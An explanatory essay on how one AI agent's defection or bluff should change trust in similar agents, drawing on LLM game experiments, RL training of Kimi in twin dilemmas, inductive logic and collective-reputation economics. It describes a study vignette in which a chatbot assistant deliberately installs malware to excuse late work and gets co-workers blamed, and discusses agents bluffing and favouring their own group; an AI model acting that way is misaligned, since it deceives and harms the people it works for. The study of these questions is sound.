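Records of play against preset opponents test this explanation more cleanly. Two agents that have cooperated with each other before might do so again out of reciprocity, whether or not they think they are alike, but agents that have only played the same third parties have no past cooperation to reciprocate. Records also give an agent more information than a percentage score does, since the agent can check whether the other player acted as it did in the situations most like the present one. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* withheld such records to isolate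 the effect of the score.

### Training against copies

Kimi K2.6 was one of the six models that cooperated fully at high similarity scores. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested whether further training could change its view of such games. The training was reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn high grades, on 32 Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold or slash their price, and the other stallholder is the same model reading the same instructions. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the copy 2.

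For each problem, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and graded each one by its average payoff against the other 15. The training then reinforced answers with above-average grades and discouraged the rest. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are to cooperate:

- Each cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages 0.47 points.
- Each defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 1.6 points.
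- The average for the whole group is 0.75, so the training favours defection.

The same happens with any mixture of answers. If 15 of the 16 cooperate, the one defector gets 2 points and each cooperator gets less than 1. This method grades each answer while holding the others fixed, as a causal decision theorist would. It pushes the model towards mutual defection, which gives every answer 0 points, although universal cooperation would give each 1 point. The copies remain exact copies, so a high similarity score would not show whether this change had happened.

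The training also affected how Kimi answered abstract questions. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, while 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi answered yes 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times out of 20 afterwards.

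The new attitude depended on the wording of the question. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating with copies, recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training. The experimenters acknowledge they chose a simple setting to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train models on problems that directly mirror theirs, though other training with several agents might have a weaker effect in the same direction. Further training might also reverse the effect.

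GPT 5.4 mini's constant defection may be a poor guide to how stronger models behave. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, both chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. However, a model that endorses a theory when asked may not cooperate when points are at stake.

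### One agent's failure and trust in the others

In all these experiments, a model decides how to act towards an agent like itself. The seller instead has to decide whether to trust B after seeing A default. Two studies by the same researcher come closest to testing how models make this kind of decision.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used a game in which four teammates each know one part of a password and must assemble all four parts to escape. An agent can pay a coin to check another part, or volunteer the whole password, but a wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth. Chen treated a drop in checking as a sign of trust. When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models checked 60–85% less than they did without memory of earlier games.

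In another condition, the scripted teammate gave one wrong answer in the first game and was reliable afterwards. Chen compared the share of checks aimed at this teammate with the share in the memoryless versions. On that measure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated on the culprit, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 spread their checks across the team. Multiplying Chen's average number of checks by the share aimed at the culprit gives rough counts, which suggest a different picture:

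| Model | Checks per game on the scripted teammate, if it never failed → if it failed once | Checks per game on the rest of the team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.06 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 → 0.52 | 1.17 → 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 1.67 → 1.65 |

By this count, Gemini's checks on the other teammates increased the most, roughly tripling after a failure. Sonnet's checking hardly changed after a single early failure, but it increased when the scripted teammate failed twice after three reliable games. These are averages over only five runs without a failure and ten with one.

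So distrust spread to teammates who had done nothing wrong, but not necessarily because they resembled the culprit. The agents never saw the wrong answer directly. They could infer a mistake when teammates endorsed conflicting answers or a volunteer died, and an agent that doesn't know who made the mistake has good reason to check everyone. The failure was also an error rather than a defection, and Chen didn't vary how similar the teammates were.

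Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave the agents one-off decisions in which they could also keep points for themselves. With GPT-4.1 mini, the group names alone led agents to give a fellow member 1.8 points more than an outsider. The history of the ten rounds added another 3.8 points of favouritism, or 3.5 points when the recipients were newcomers and the agent knew only their group. The conduct of some members therefore changed how agents treated others they had never met.

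After a scandal involving one member, however, agents gave less to the offender but didn't punish the rest of the group. An individual's record could also matter more than its group membership. When a fellow member had been stingy and an outsider generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the outsider, and only the four smallest favoured the fellow member. Some of the newest models showed almost no favouritism after the ten rounds, with GPT-6 Astra splitting the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies.

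Punishing only the offender was reasonable here. Chen assigned the group names at random, and all the agents in a society ran on the same model, so the offender was no more similar to members of its own group than to outsiders. The seller's position would be closer to that of an agent who learned that only one of the groups ran on the offender's model.

Models may also make poor use of second-hand evidence. In Tewolde's comparison, showing models a player's recent dealings with others raised cooperation from 0.07 to only 0.32. Cooperation was 0.23 when the record also covered the past dealings of that player's partners, and of their partners in turn. In both versions, the models' reasoning contained more uncertainty about other players' intentions than it did under repetition, mediation or contracts.

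No published experiment seems to have tested the seller's inference directly. An experimenter could show a model that A defected, give it a score for how similar B is to A, and measure how far its trust in B falls as the score rises. Some of the scores should come from coin tosses, since a model that trusts B less after a random score is responding only to the label.

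## How far one defection should lower trust in similar agents

One can calculate what the seller should conclude even without an experiment on her inference. Suppose 80% of buyers are reliable and pay 95% of the time, while the other 20% are unreliable and pay 20% of the time. The seller doesn't know which type A or B is. Because of what they have in common, she thinks that B is the same type as A with probability s, and that otherwise B's type is independent of A's. Given their types, A and B decide independently.

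Her trust in each of them starts at 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. Then A keeps the goods and doesn't pay.

1. Reliable buyers who default make up 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of all buyers, and unreliable buyers who default make up 0.2 × 0.80 = 16%.
2. A must belong to one of these groups, so the probability that A is reliable falls from 80% to 4/20, or 20%.
3. Her trust in A falls from 0.80 to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.35.
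4. If B is the same type as A, she should trust B exactly as much as A, at 0.35. If B's type is unrelated, her trust should stay at 0.80. Her trust in B is therefore 0.35s + 0.80(1 − s), which is 0.80 − 0.45s.

At s = 0.5, trust in B falls to 0.575. Suppose an order costs her $60 to fill and sells for $100. She should ship if her trust is above 0.60, so after A's default she should turn B away if s is above 0.44. But A's default can't lower her trust in B below 0.35, however similar A and B are, because reliable buyers sometimes default and unreliable ones sometimes pay.

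If A had paid, the seller's trust in B would have risen only to 0.80 + 0.1125s, because she already expected A to pay. The dependence between A and B, C, is the difference between this figure and 0.80 − 0.45s, her trust in B after A's default, so C = 0.5625s. In any model, A's default lowers the seller's trust in B by C times her prior trust in A, which here is 0.5625s × 0.80 = 0.45s.

### Learning how similar two buyers are

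A's default doesn't change s, because A was equally likely to default whether or not B resembles it. B's own conduct does change it. Suppose s is 0.5, and the seller takes the risk and ships to B. B pays with probability 0.35 if it is A's type and 0.80 if it is unrelated, so a payment makes it less likely that they are the same type:

| What has happened | s | Trust in B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.80 |
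| A defaulted | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| A defaulted, then B paid | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| A defaulted, then B defaulted | 0.76 | 0.24 |

A single payment by B raises the seller's trust in B slightly above its starting point. Because of A's default, that trust is still below the 0.91 it would have reached after the same payment if the seller had never dealt with A.

B's payment can also change how much she should trust buyers she hasn't met. If A and B learned the job from the same manual, A's default and B's payment are some evidence that the manual matters less than she thought. Argenziano and Gilboa (2023), in *Similarity Nash Equilibria in Statistical Games*, study this kind of learning, which they call second-order induction. It uses past cases to learn which features make cases similar, whereas ordinary induction predicts a new case from similar past cases.

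Their main example is the collapse of the Soviet bloc. In 1989, Hungarians who wondered whether a revolution would succeed could look at three earlier attempts. Those in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 had failed. Poland's had just succeeded, and it was the only one since the Soviet Union had adopted Glasnost, its policy of greater openness. The Hungarians could count all three attempts or only Poland's. Argenziano and Gilboa assume that people choose the method that would have done best at predicting each known case from the others:

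- If people ignore Glasnost, they predict each failure from one failure and one success, which gives a 1/2 chance of success. They predict Poland from two failures, which gives 0. The squared errors are 1/4, 1/4 and 1, for a total of 1.5.
- If people count only cases from the same side of Glasnost, the two failures predict each other perfectly. Poland has no similar case, so they guess 1/2, and the total squared error is 0.25.

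The second method does better, so the estimated chance of success in Hungary becomes one out of one instead of one out of three. If Poland's revolution had failed too, ignoring Glasnost would have given perfect predictions.

Argenziano and Gilboa prove a general version of this. Suppose a feature appears for the first time after a history with at least three cases of each outcome. If the first case with the feature has the outcome that was rarer before, people start to take the feature into account. Otherwise they go on ignoring it. For example, say 32 of the seller's first 40 buyers paid, and A is the first buyer who learned from the manual. If A pays, the seller ignores the manual. If A defaults, the seller starts to count it and predicts B's conduct from A's alone, so her trust in B drops from 0.80 to zero. If she ships anyway and B pays, she goes back to ignoring the manual, and her trust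 in its next reader is 33/42, or 0.79.

This is much more abrupt than the Bayesian update, because the method has to count the manual fully or not at all. Argenziano and Gilboa chose the method as a plausible model of how most people think, and it would be poor advice for the seller. It suggests why a first failure can so badly damage trust in everyone who shares a conspicuous label with the agent that failed.

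It also suggests that people treat a new currency as a new era only if the first results under it differ from what came before. Israel replaced the lira with the shekel in 1980 without changing its budget, and inflation kept rising. In 1985 it introduced the new shekel along with budget cuts, and inflation fell. Similarly, a vendor whose purchasing program has a record of defaults would gain little by renaming it unless the first buyers to run the renamed program paid their bills.

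### Letting one record count towards another

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to write general rules for induction. Rudolf Carnap's mature rule predicts an outcome from how often it has occurred, adjusted by starting weights. The seller could use this rule to pool A's and B's records or to keep them separate, but not to count one of A's orders half as much as one of B's own when predicting B.

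Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, proposes a rule that allows this. The probability that B's next order has a given outcome is

(b + βa + w) / (n + βm + W).

Here b of B's n past orders and a of A's m past orders had that outcome, w is the outcome's starting weight, and W is the sum of the starting weights for all outcomes. β is how much each of A's orders counts towards predictions about B. If β is 0, A's orders are ignored, and if β is 1, each counts as much as one of B's own.

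Suppose the seller starts with a weight of 4 on paying on time and 1 on defaulting. Before any orders, she gives B a 4/5, or 0.8, chance of paying on time. If A then defaults once and β is 0.5, the chance falls to 4/5.5, or 0.73. If β is 1, it falls to 4/6, or 0.67.

A's record has its own parameter for how much B's conduct affects predictions about A, so that effect can be smaller than the effect of A's conduct on predictions about B. This fits the earlier case where B defaults whenever A does and often when A doesn't. But neither parameter can be negative, so the seller can't use the rule to learn about A from a program that does the opposite.

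Huttegger derives the rule from a short list of assumptions, for cases with at least three possible outcomes, such as paying on time, paying late and never paying. One assumption is that the seller learns nothing about how the present order will turn out from knowing who she will serve later. A seller who turns B away whenever A defaults violates this assumption, because if she knew that she would serve B next, she could infer that A would pay. *Analogical Predictive Probabilities* (2019) extends the theory to more than two kinds of agent.

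The influence of A's record never fades under this rule. Suppose A has defaulted on 100 orders and B has paid on time for all 100 of its own. With β = 0.5, the seller would give B only a 104/155 chance, or 0.67, of paying on time next. Many philosophers would call this a fault, since they expect predictions to approach the observed frequencies. Huttegger replies that a lasting influence is appropriate when something continues to link the two records, as when the same changing environment affects how men and women respond to a treatment.

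The statistician Bruno de Finetti described a kind of analogy whose influence does fade. If two coins have related biases, flips of one help to predict the other at first, but after enough flips of the second coin, the first no longer matters. The model with reliable and unreliable buyers works this way, which seems right for two people who once read the same manual but would be wrong for two programs that a single vendor keeps updating. The latest update might have changed both programs, so A's default yesterday is a warning about B however long B's good record is. The seller would then want to give more weight to A's recent orders, which Huttegger's rule doesn't do.

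### Why a distance is not enough

The seller still needs a value for s or β, and the distance between A and B doesn't determine which rule she should use to convert it into one. Suppose she has measured that distance by one of the methods for comparing procedures, and it is 0.1. She could set s to 1 minus the distance, which gives 0.9, or to e to the power of −10 times the distance, which gives 0.37. Both rules are smooth and give identical procedures an s of 1. After A's default, her trust in B is 0.395 under the first rule and 0.63 under the second, so with a threshold of 0.60 she ships only under the second.

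She could estimate s from experience by looking at other pairs of buyers about 0.1 apart. In the two-type model, both members of a pair default on their first orders with probability 0.04 + 0.09s, so if both defaulted in 8.5% of these pairs, s is about 0.5. But she would need about 1,500 separate pairs to estimate s to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, even if she already knew how often each type pays.

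Logic is unlikely to determine how far trust should fall. Spohn, in *Analogy and Inductive Logic*, concludes that attempts to accommodate analogy in inductive logic lead back to the subjective view of probability, which allows rational people to start from different judgements. *Analogy*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, reports that attempts to find formal criteria for good analogies have had "mixed success, at best".

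With more than two agents, the correlations also limit one another. If the correlation is 0.9 between A and B and 0.9 between B and a third buyer, E, then the correlation between A and E must be at least 0.62. The limit is stricter if each buyer pays 80% of the time. Two unrelated buyers would then act differently 32% of the time, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces that to 3.2%. A and E can differ only when A differs from B or B differs from E, so they differ at most 6.4% of the time, which means their correlation is at least 0.8.

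A careless rule for converting distances into correlations can break this limit even if the distances are valid. Suppose the seller assumes a correlation of 0.9 between any two buyers within 0.1 of each other and 0 between buyers further apart. If A and E are each 0.1 from B and 0.2 from each other, her distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but no set of probabilities matches her correlations.

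The general limit is very loose for weaker links. If both correlations are 0.7, the correlation between A and E can be slightly negative. So the seller can pass distrust along a chain of near-copies for a step or two, but if the buyers are merely similar, she has to check the two ends directly.

### Defections that reveal little about B

The fall to 0.575 assumes that the seller knows only that A didn't pay. Learning why can shrink the effect or reverse it.

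The situation may have made almost anyone default. Suppose a credit crunch leaves reliable buyers paying 30% of their bills and unreliable ones 10%. A reliable buyer is then nearly as likely to default as an unreliable one, so the seller's trust in A for ordinary times falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. With s = 0.5, her trust in B falls to 0.78. Shipping to B is still unsafe if B is caught in the same crunch, because it will pay only about a quarter of the time, as would a buyer who had nothing in common with A.

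Noise has a similar effect. Suppose the bank loses one payment in ten. A missing payment is then weaker evidence that A didn't pay, so the seller's trust in A falls to 0.51 instead of 0.35, and her trust in B to 0.66 instead of 0.575. If the bank later admits that it lost the money, the seller learns that A did pay, and her trust in B should *rise* to 0.86.

A may also have defected because its inputs differed from B's. The purchasing program pays when future dealings are worth more than the bill. Suppose A owed $500 but was about to leave the market, so it valued future dealings at only $200. If B runs the same rule and also owes $500, but values future dealings at $900, it will pay. The more certain the seller is that B follows A's rule, the more she should trust B with this order, even though A just defaulted on an order of the same size.

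Sellers can rarely see such estimates. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) analyses what observers can learn when they see an agent's actions but not the information behind them. In one of its games, a guard faces a series of visitors, each of whom decides whether to attack. The guard gets an imperfect signal of whether the visitor is attacking, then decides whether to fight. Later visitors know how often the guard has fought, but not whether anyone had attacked. A guard that has fought half the time may fight only when it detects an attack, or it may fight at random. Visitors can't tell from the record which policy the guard follows, although only the first would deter them.

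Visitors can sometimes use the guard's incentives to tell the policies apart. If fighting lowers the guard's payoff less when it has detected an attack than when it hasn't, a rational guard that fights half the time will do its fighting after detecting attacks, because any other way of fighting equally often would lower its payoff more. A patient guard can then build the reputation it wants. Suppose the guard's signals are right 95% of the time, and its payoff is 1 if it neither detects an attack nor fights, 0.3 if it detects an attack and lets it pass, and 0 if it detects an attack and fights. A patient guard is assured of about 0.95 per round if fighting lowers its payoff less when it has detected an attack, but gets only about 0.34 if fighting lowers its payoff less when it hasn't and visitors think it very unlikely that the guard is committed to fighting only attackers.

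The seller can reason in the same way. A gains most by defaulting when the bill is large and future dealings are worth little, so if A defaults on a fifth of its orders, those are probably the orders it defaults on. If she also has reason to think B uses A's rule, she can ship B a small order at the start of a long relationship, even though she knows nothing about A's estimates.

### Bluffs

A missed payment may be the bank's fault, but a proven bluff means that A, following its procedure, was never going to carry out the threat or promise, and B may share that procedure. How far the bluff should lower the seller's trust in B depends on how much bluffing the seller already expected and how much agents differ in their readiness to bluff.

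Compare two markets, with s = 0.5 in both. In one, buyers have a reputation for keeping promises. In the other, everyone haggles, and empty announcements are common:

| | Promise-keepers' market | Hagglers' market |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents | 95% of agents, who bluff 1% of the time | 90% of agents, who bluff 30% of the time |
| The rest | 5% of agents, who bluff 60% of the time | 10% of agents, who bluff 60% of the time |
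| Trust in B's word before A's bluff | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Trust in B's word after A's bluff | 0.75 | 0.66 |

A's bluff lowers trust in B by 0.21 in the first market but by only 0.01 in the second. In the first market, agents in the untrustworthy minority are 60 times as likely to bluff as ordinary agents, so the bluff nearly identifies A as one of them. In the second, they are only twice as likely to bluff.

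An exposed bluff can be surprising without being a reason to distrust similar agents. If the seller already knew that every agent bluffed exactly 1% of the time, catching one bluffing would be a surprise, but the seller would learn nothing new about B.

A count of exposed bluffs can also mislead, because a threat is tested only when its target refuses. Suppose A has threatened ten sellers. Nine gave in, and when the tenth refused, A did nothing. This counts as one failure in one test, rather than one bluff in ten. Promises are easier to check, since each one must eventually be kept or broken.

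A bluffed threat may also be a poor guide to whether an agent keeps its promises. A buyer might routinely threaten to take its business elsewhere without meaning it and still pay every bill. Thomas Schelling, whom Luo and Wolitzky quote, observed that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice", so a threat to shoot anyone who steps forward also needs an assurance not to shoot anyone who stops. An agent that shoots either way has carried out its threat but broken the assurance. If A shot someone who had stopped, the seller should worry about B's promises, because A failed to hold back after the other side had complied. She has less reason to worry if A only failed to shoot someone who stepped forward.

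Observers often can't tell whether a statement was a bluff. A buyer who says cash is tight may be telling the truth, and a seller may see only how often buyers say it. If A says it as often as other buyers do, one more such claim tells her almost nothing about A or B. Luo and Wolitzky find that even a small disincentive to lie, if it takes the right form, can let a patient speaker build a reputation for making such statements only when circumstances warrant them, although listeners never see those circumstances.

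### How distrust spreads among people

In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis measured how far one agent's misconduct affects people's opinion of its group. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about a workplace assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its late work, and its co-workers got into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely assistants of that kind were in general.

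The second experiment, with 684 participants, used the same story but called the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of assistants:

| Group | Rating of the assistant, harmless → harmful | Rating of the group, harmless → harmful | Group's rise as a share of the assistant's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.63 → 4.53 | 2.74 → 3.93 | 63% |
| Human assistants | 2.67 → 5.30 | 2.67 → 3.49 | 31% |
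| AIs in general | 2.38 → 5.17 | 2.51 → 3.61 | 39% |
| Humans in general | 2.70 → 5.58 | 4.05 → 4.15 | 3% |

The last column corresponds roughly to s, because in the two-type model, trust in B falls by s times the fall in trust in A. The match is only rough because the ratings measure expected immorality, not the probability of keeping one's word, and because participants judged a whole group instead of predicting what its next member would do.

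In the first experiment, the group ratings rose by 1.19 points for chatbots and 0.82 for human assistants, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, the rating of AIs rose clearly and the rating of humans hardly changed. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They suggest that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied, but they didn't test this explanation, and they changed several things between the experiments.

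The double standard may not be a mistake. Someone who has known thousands of people should barely revise her view of humanity after reading about one more. Someone who has dealt with only a few AI systems has less evidence about them, so a new case should change her view more, even if she thinks AIs vary as much as humans do. The same reasoning would explain why distrust spread to human assistants, since most people know few of them.

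How far distrust should have spread depends on what the chatbot ran on, which participants didn't know. If another chatbot uses the same model and similar instructions, 63% could be too low. For AI systems with different makers and jobs, 39% looks high.

In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied failures in public services, where extending distrust from one system to another is harder to justify. For example, an Arkansas system for allocating disability benefits had wrongly cut people's hours of care, and a Michigan system had falsely accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud. Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, people who learned that one algorithm had failed expected another to fail, and they generalised more between algorithms than between human officials. The paper attributes this to people's belief that algorithms are more alike than humans are.

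Longoni and colleagues doubt that the belief is true of government systems. Agencies either build their own or hire various contractors, so two of these systems may have little in common beyond being called algorithms. Two officials trained in the same office from the same handbook could easily be more alike.

People can also conclude too much about the system that failed. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes lab experiments in which people expected AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do. When an AI failed at something a person would find easy, they inferred that it must also be bad at harder tasks, which need not follow. In the two-type model, this would be like overestimating how far A's default lowers the chance that A is reliable. Trust in B would then fall too far even if the seller had estimated s correctly.

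### Other German carmakers after the Volkswagen scandal

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. This was a bluff in the sense used here, because Volkswagen had promised clean engines and the software was never going to keep them clean on the road.

Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated how much the Volkswagen emissions scandal harmed Germany's other carmakers. They compared the change in these firms' performance with the change in other firms' performance, and used a demand model to express the effect in dollars. Consumers' valuation of the other German makers' vehicles fell by $2,057 on average, and the makers' annual sales fell by 34.6%.

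The drop in valuation is a better guide than the sales figure to how far buyers' opinions of these firms changed. Car buyers usually have close alternatives, so a modest drop in what one make is worth to them can send them to another. The sales figure therefore doesn't mean that buyers trusted these firms a third less. The drop in valuation may also include worries about resale value, however. Comparing firms leaves out any distrust that spread equally to all carmakers, so the scandal's total effect could have been larger.

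Buyers had some reason to generalise. The other German carmakers faced the same emissions rules and had also invested heavily in diesel, so they had a similar temptation to cheat. Unlike the default that the seller saw, which could have been an accident, software that detects a test is there by design. In 2020 Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle US allegations that its diesels had also used software to cheat emissions tests.

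Nationality was still a crude way to decide which firms to distrust. Any firm that sold diesels under the same rules, German or not, had a similar temptation to cheat. Someone shopping for a petrol car had less reason to care about diesel software, unless she took the scandal as a sign of how German firms treat their customers. Second-order induction could have produced this pattern, because Volkswagen's cheating was a surprise and buyers could easily associate it with the firm being German. Selling diesels under the same rules would have predicted cheating better, but a buyer in a showroom was less likely to think of it.

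## Whether shared distrust deters defection

Other German carmakers lost sales because of Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Those lost sales didn't hurt Volkswagen, so a selfish firm in its place would have had no reason to count them when deciding whether to cheat. Shared distrust can deter an agent from defecting only if some of the distrust falls on that agent, it cares about the others, or it treats its own choice as evidence of theirs.

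### One defector among a hundred

One researcher proposed that strangers might cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because observers can't fully tell them apart. Suppose an observer cooperates only with agents it expects to cooperate, and it knows that an agent belongs to a set S but can't distinguish between the set's members. If one more member defects, an observer with accurate beliefs about the set raises the probability of defection it assigns to each member by 1 divided by the number of members.

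Suppose S has 100 members. A member gains 1 by defecting, and each member would lose 10 if the observer went from expecting no defection to expecting only defection. Each member then loses 0.1 from the drop in trust after one defection, and the whole group loses 10.

A selfish causal reasoner defects because it gains 1 and its own loss is only 0.1. If all 100 members reason this way, each gains 1 and loses 10 from everyone's defections. In a group of fewer than ten, the defector's own loss would exceed its gain, so this kind of agent would cooperate only in a small group.

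An evidential reasoner also considers what its choice indicates about the other members. Suppose that defecting raises the share of members it expects to defect by 0.2. If the observer's beliefs shift by the same amount, the reasoner expects to lose 2 by defecting, so it refrains. This loss doesn't shrink as the group grows, as long as the increase stays at 0.2.

Caring about the other members can deter a causal reasoner too. Its defection causes the other 99 members a total loss of 9.9, so it refrains if it gives their losses more than 1/11 of the weight it gives its own.

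For an evidential reasoner who cares about others, the sum also includes what the other defectors gain. A rise of 0.2 means 20 more defections, which bring the defectors 20 and lose the group 200. An agent that cares equally about everyone expects losses ten times as large as the gains. But if 19 particular members are certain to choose as it does, the other 80 choose independently, and it cares only about itself and the 19, then the agents it cares about gain 20 and lose 40. The case for refraining is weaker here because the agents it cares about are the ones who would profit from defecting.

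The researcher was least sure of the assumption that the observer doesn't know which member of S it faces but has beliefs about S that are right on average. This assumption extends the correlation between the members' choices to the observer's expectations. If those expectations changed only half as much as the members' conduct, the evidential reasoner would lose 1 by defecting and would be indifferent. If the observer couldn't reason accurately about such agents at all, the evidential reasoner would lose nothing. The 0.2 is also uncertain, because the researcher thought the correlation between strangers could be extremely small.

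Unlike this observer, the seller knows which buyer defaulted, so her trust in A fell further than her trust in B. If she couldn't tell the buyers apart, A would bear a smaller share of the damage.

### Free riding on a shared name

Economists study the selfish causal case as collective reputation, the trust observers place in a group because they can't fully tell its members apart. In *Collective Reputation and Quality*, Winfree and McCluskey consider firms that sell under a regional label, such as Washington apple growers. The price depends on the label's reputation, which gradually adjusts to the average quality of the fruit. Each grower pays the full cost of its own quality but has only a small effect on the average.

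The extent of free riding depends on how growers expect one another to react. Suppose the price rises in proportion to reputation, the cost of quality rises with its square, growers discount the future at 5% a year, and reputation moves towards current quality at a rate of 50% a year. Winfree and McCluskey's equations then give these levels of quality, as a percentage of what a single, perfectly patient grower would supply:

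| Growers | If the others never react | If the others match the label's current reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% |

In the last column, a grower who cuts quality lowers the label's reputation, the other growers then cut quality too, and everyone's price falls further. A grower who reasons causally can count this loss because their own conduct causes it. The prospect of this loss limits free riding in a group of ten, but much less in a group of a hundred.

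Winfree and McCluskey suggest a minimum quality standard, or a threat by the other growers to lower their own quality for a time if the label's reputation drops. The threat is awkward to carry out because the label takes time to recover from the punishment. Tracing each apple to its grower would remove the underlying problem.

Blurring individual reputations can also strengthen incentives. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2017), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, imagine two limousine drivers whose company can publish reviews with or without their names. With named reviews, a driver with an excellent record may stop trying, since another good review hardly improves it. With anonymous reviews, customers never become so certain about either driver, so each review continues to matter. But anonymity also lets each driver rely on the other's efforts. Neeman and colleagues find that the added incentive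 can outweigh this free-riding when the drivers are impatient, particularly if most drivers are competent to begin with.

The group may also include someone with a stake in every member's reputation. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022) distinguishes a global player, such as a franchisor, from local players who each serve one market. Pooling evidence from every market makes the global player easier to discipline, because its conduct becomes clearer, but also encourages local players to free-ride. If one vendor supplied the purchasing program to all 100 members of S and its income depended on their reputation, a single defection would cost the vendor up to 10. The vendor would then have a reason to prevent the defection, even though the buyer running the program had none.

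### Paying for a predecessor's conduct

Distrust of a group can cause defections. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) studies groups in which outsiders see only part of each member's record. A member would gain nothing by behaving well if outsiders saw none of her past, and they wouldn't need to consider the group if they saw all of it.

His model fits buyers who order on credit. Suppose 30% always pay, 20% never do, and 50% are opportunists who pay only when it is in their interest. In each round a buyer meets a new seller, who has a 50% chance of finding out about any past default. She offers him a large order if she is at least 70% sure that he will pay, and a small one otherwise. A large order is worth 10 more to him than a small one, defaulting on either gains him 2.5, and he values the next round at 80% of the present one. After each round newcomers replace a tenth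 of the buyers, and sellers can't tell the newcomers from the rest.

Two patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves:

- If the opportunists pay, so do 88% of the buyers with no known default, and sellers offer them large orders. An opportunist who defaulted would lose about half of his future large orders, so he pays.
- If the opportunists default, only 44% of the buyers with no known default pay. Sellers offer everyone small orders, so a clean record is worth nothing and the opportunists go on defaulting.

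Suppose the opportunists are paying, but in one round defaulting becomes so profitable that they all do it. When the temptation returns to normal, they keep defaulting, because they can't clear their records and, in this version, further defaults don't make exposure more likely.

The newcomers have done nothing wrong, but sellers suspect them too. Even if every new opportunist paid, six rounds would pass before sellers trusted buyers with no known default. In present value, a newcomer gains 9.2 by defaulting throughout those rounds and risks at most 6.6 of later business. He therefore defaults, which leaves the next newcomers in the same position. This pattern of default and distrust continues after everyone who started it has left. With these numbers, a one-round crackdown that stopped every opportunist from defaulting wouldn't end it.

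Tirole (1996) describes newcomers as suffering from an "original sin of their elders" and derives conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation. The seller may be right on each order to trust B less after A's default, but the model implies that if every seller does so, B has less to gain by paying.

A group can also protect its reputation by expelling offenders, if it can identify them. A car buyer doesn't know who fitted the brakes, but the manufacturer may know and can fire a worker for shoddy work. Tirole shows that this threat works best in firms that already have a good reputation. Firms with a poor reputation pay less, so losing the job is a smaller punishment and more workers shirk.

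### Bluffs and the race to commit

A reputation for carrying out threats can also be valuable. Tirole applies his model to officials who may refuse to issue a permit without a bribe. Suppose 20% always refuse without one, 30% always issue the permit anyway, and 50% are opportunists. A permit is worth 10 to a firm and the bribe costs 4, so a firm pays if it thinks refusal is more than 40% likely. With the same turnover and chance of discovery as before, a firm that knows nothing against an official estimates the chance of refusal at 31% if opportunists usually give in, and at 81% if they hold out. Opportunists can therefore collect bribes by holding out, provided that refusing does them little harm, and concern for their reputation then makes them carry out the threat rather than bluff.

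Bluffing also requires an observer who can't see how the agent decides. One researcher argues that agents that bargain by modelling each other's reasoning can't bluff, because anyone who could follow A's reasoning would see that A didn't intend to carry out its threat. A would then have to actually commit itself, and would want to do so before the other agent did.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. If both do it at once, they crash. Among agents that model each other, the one that learns of the other's commitment before making its own is under pressure to give way, regardless of which commits earlier in time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought very much, a situation known as a commitment race.

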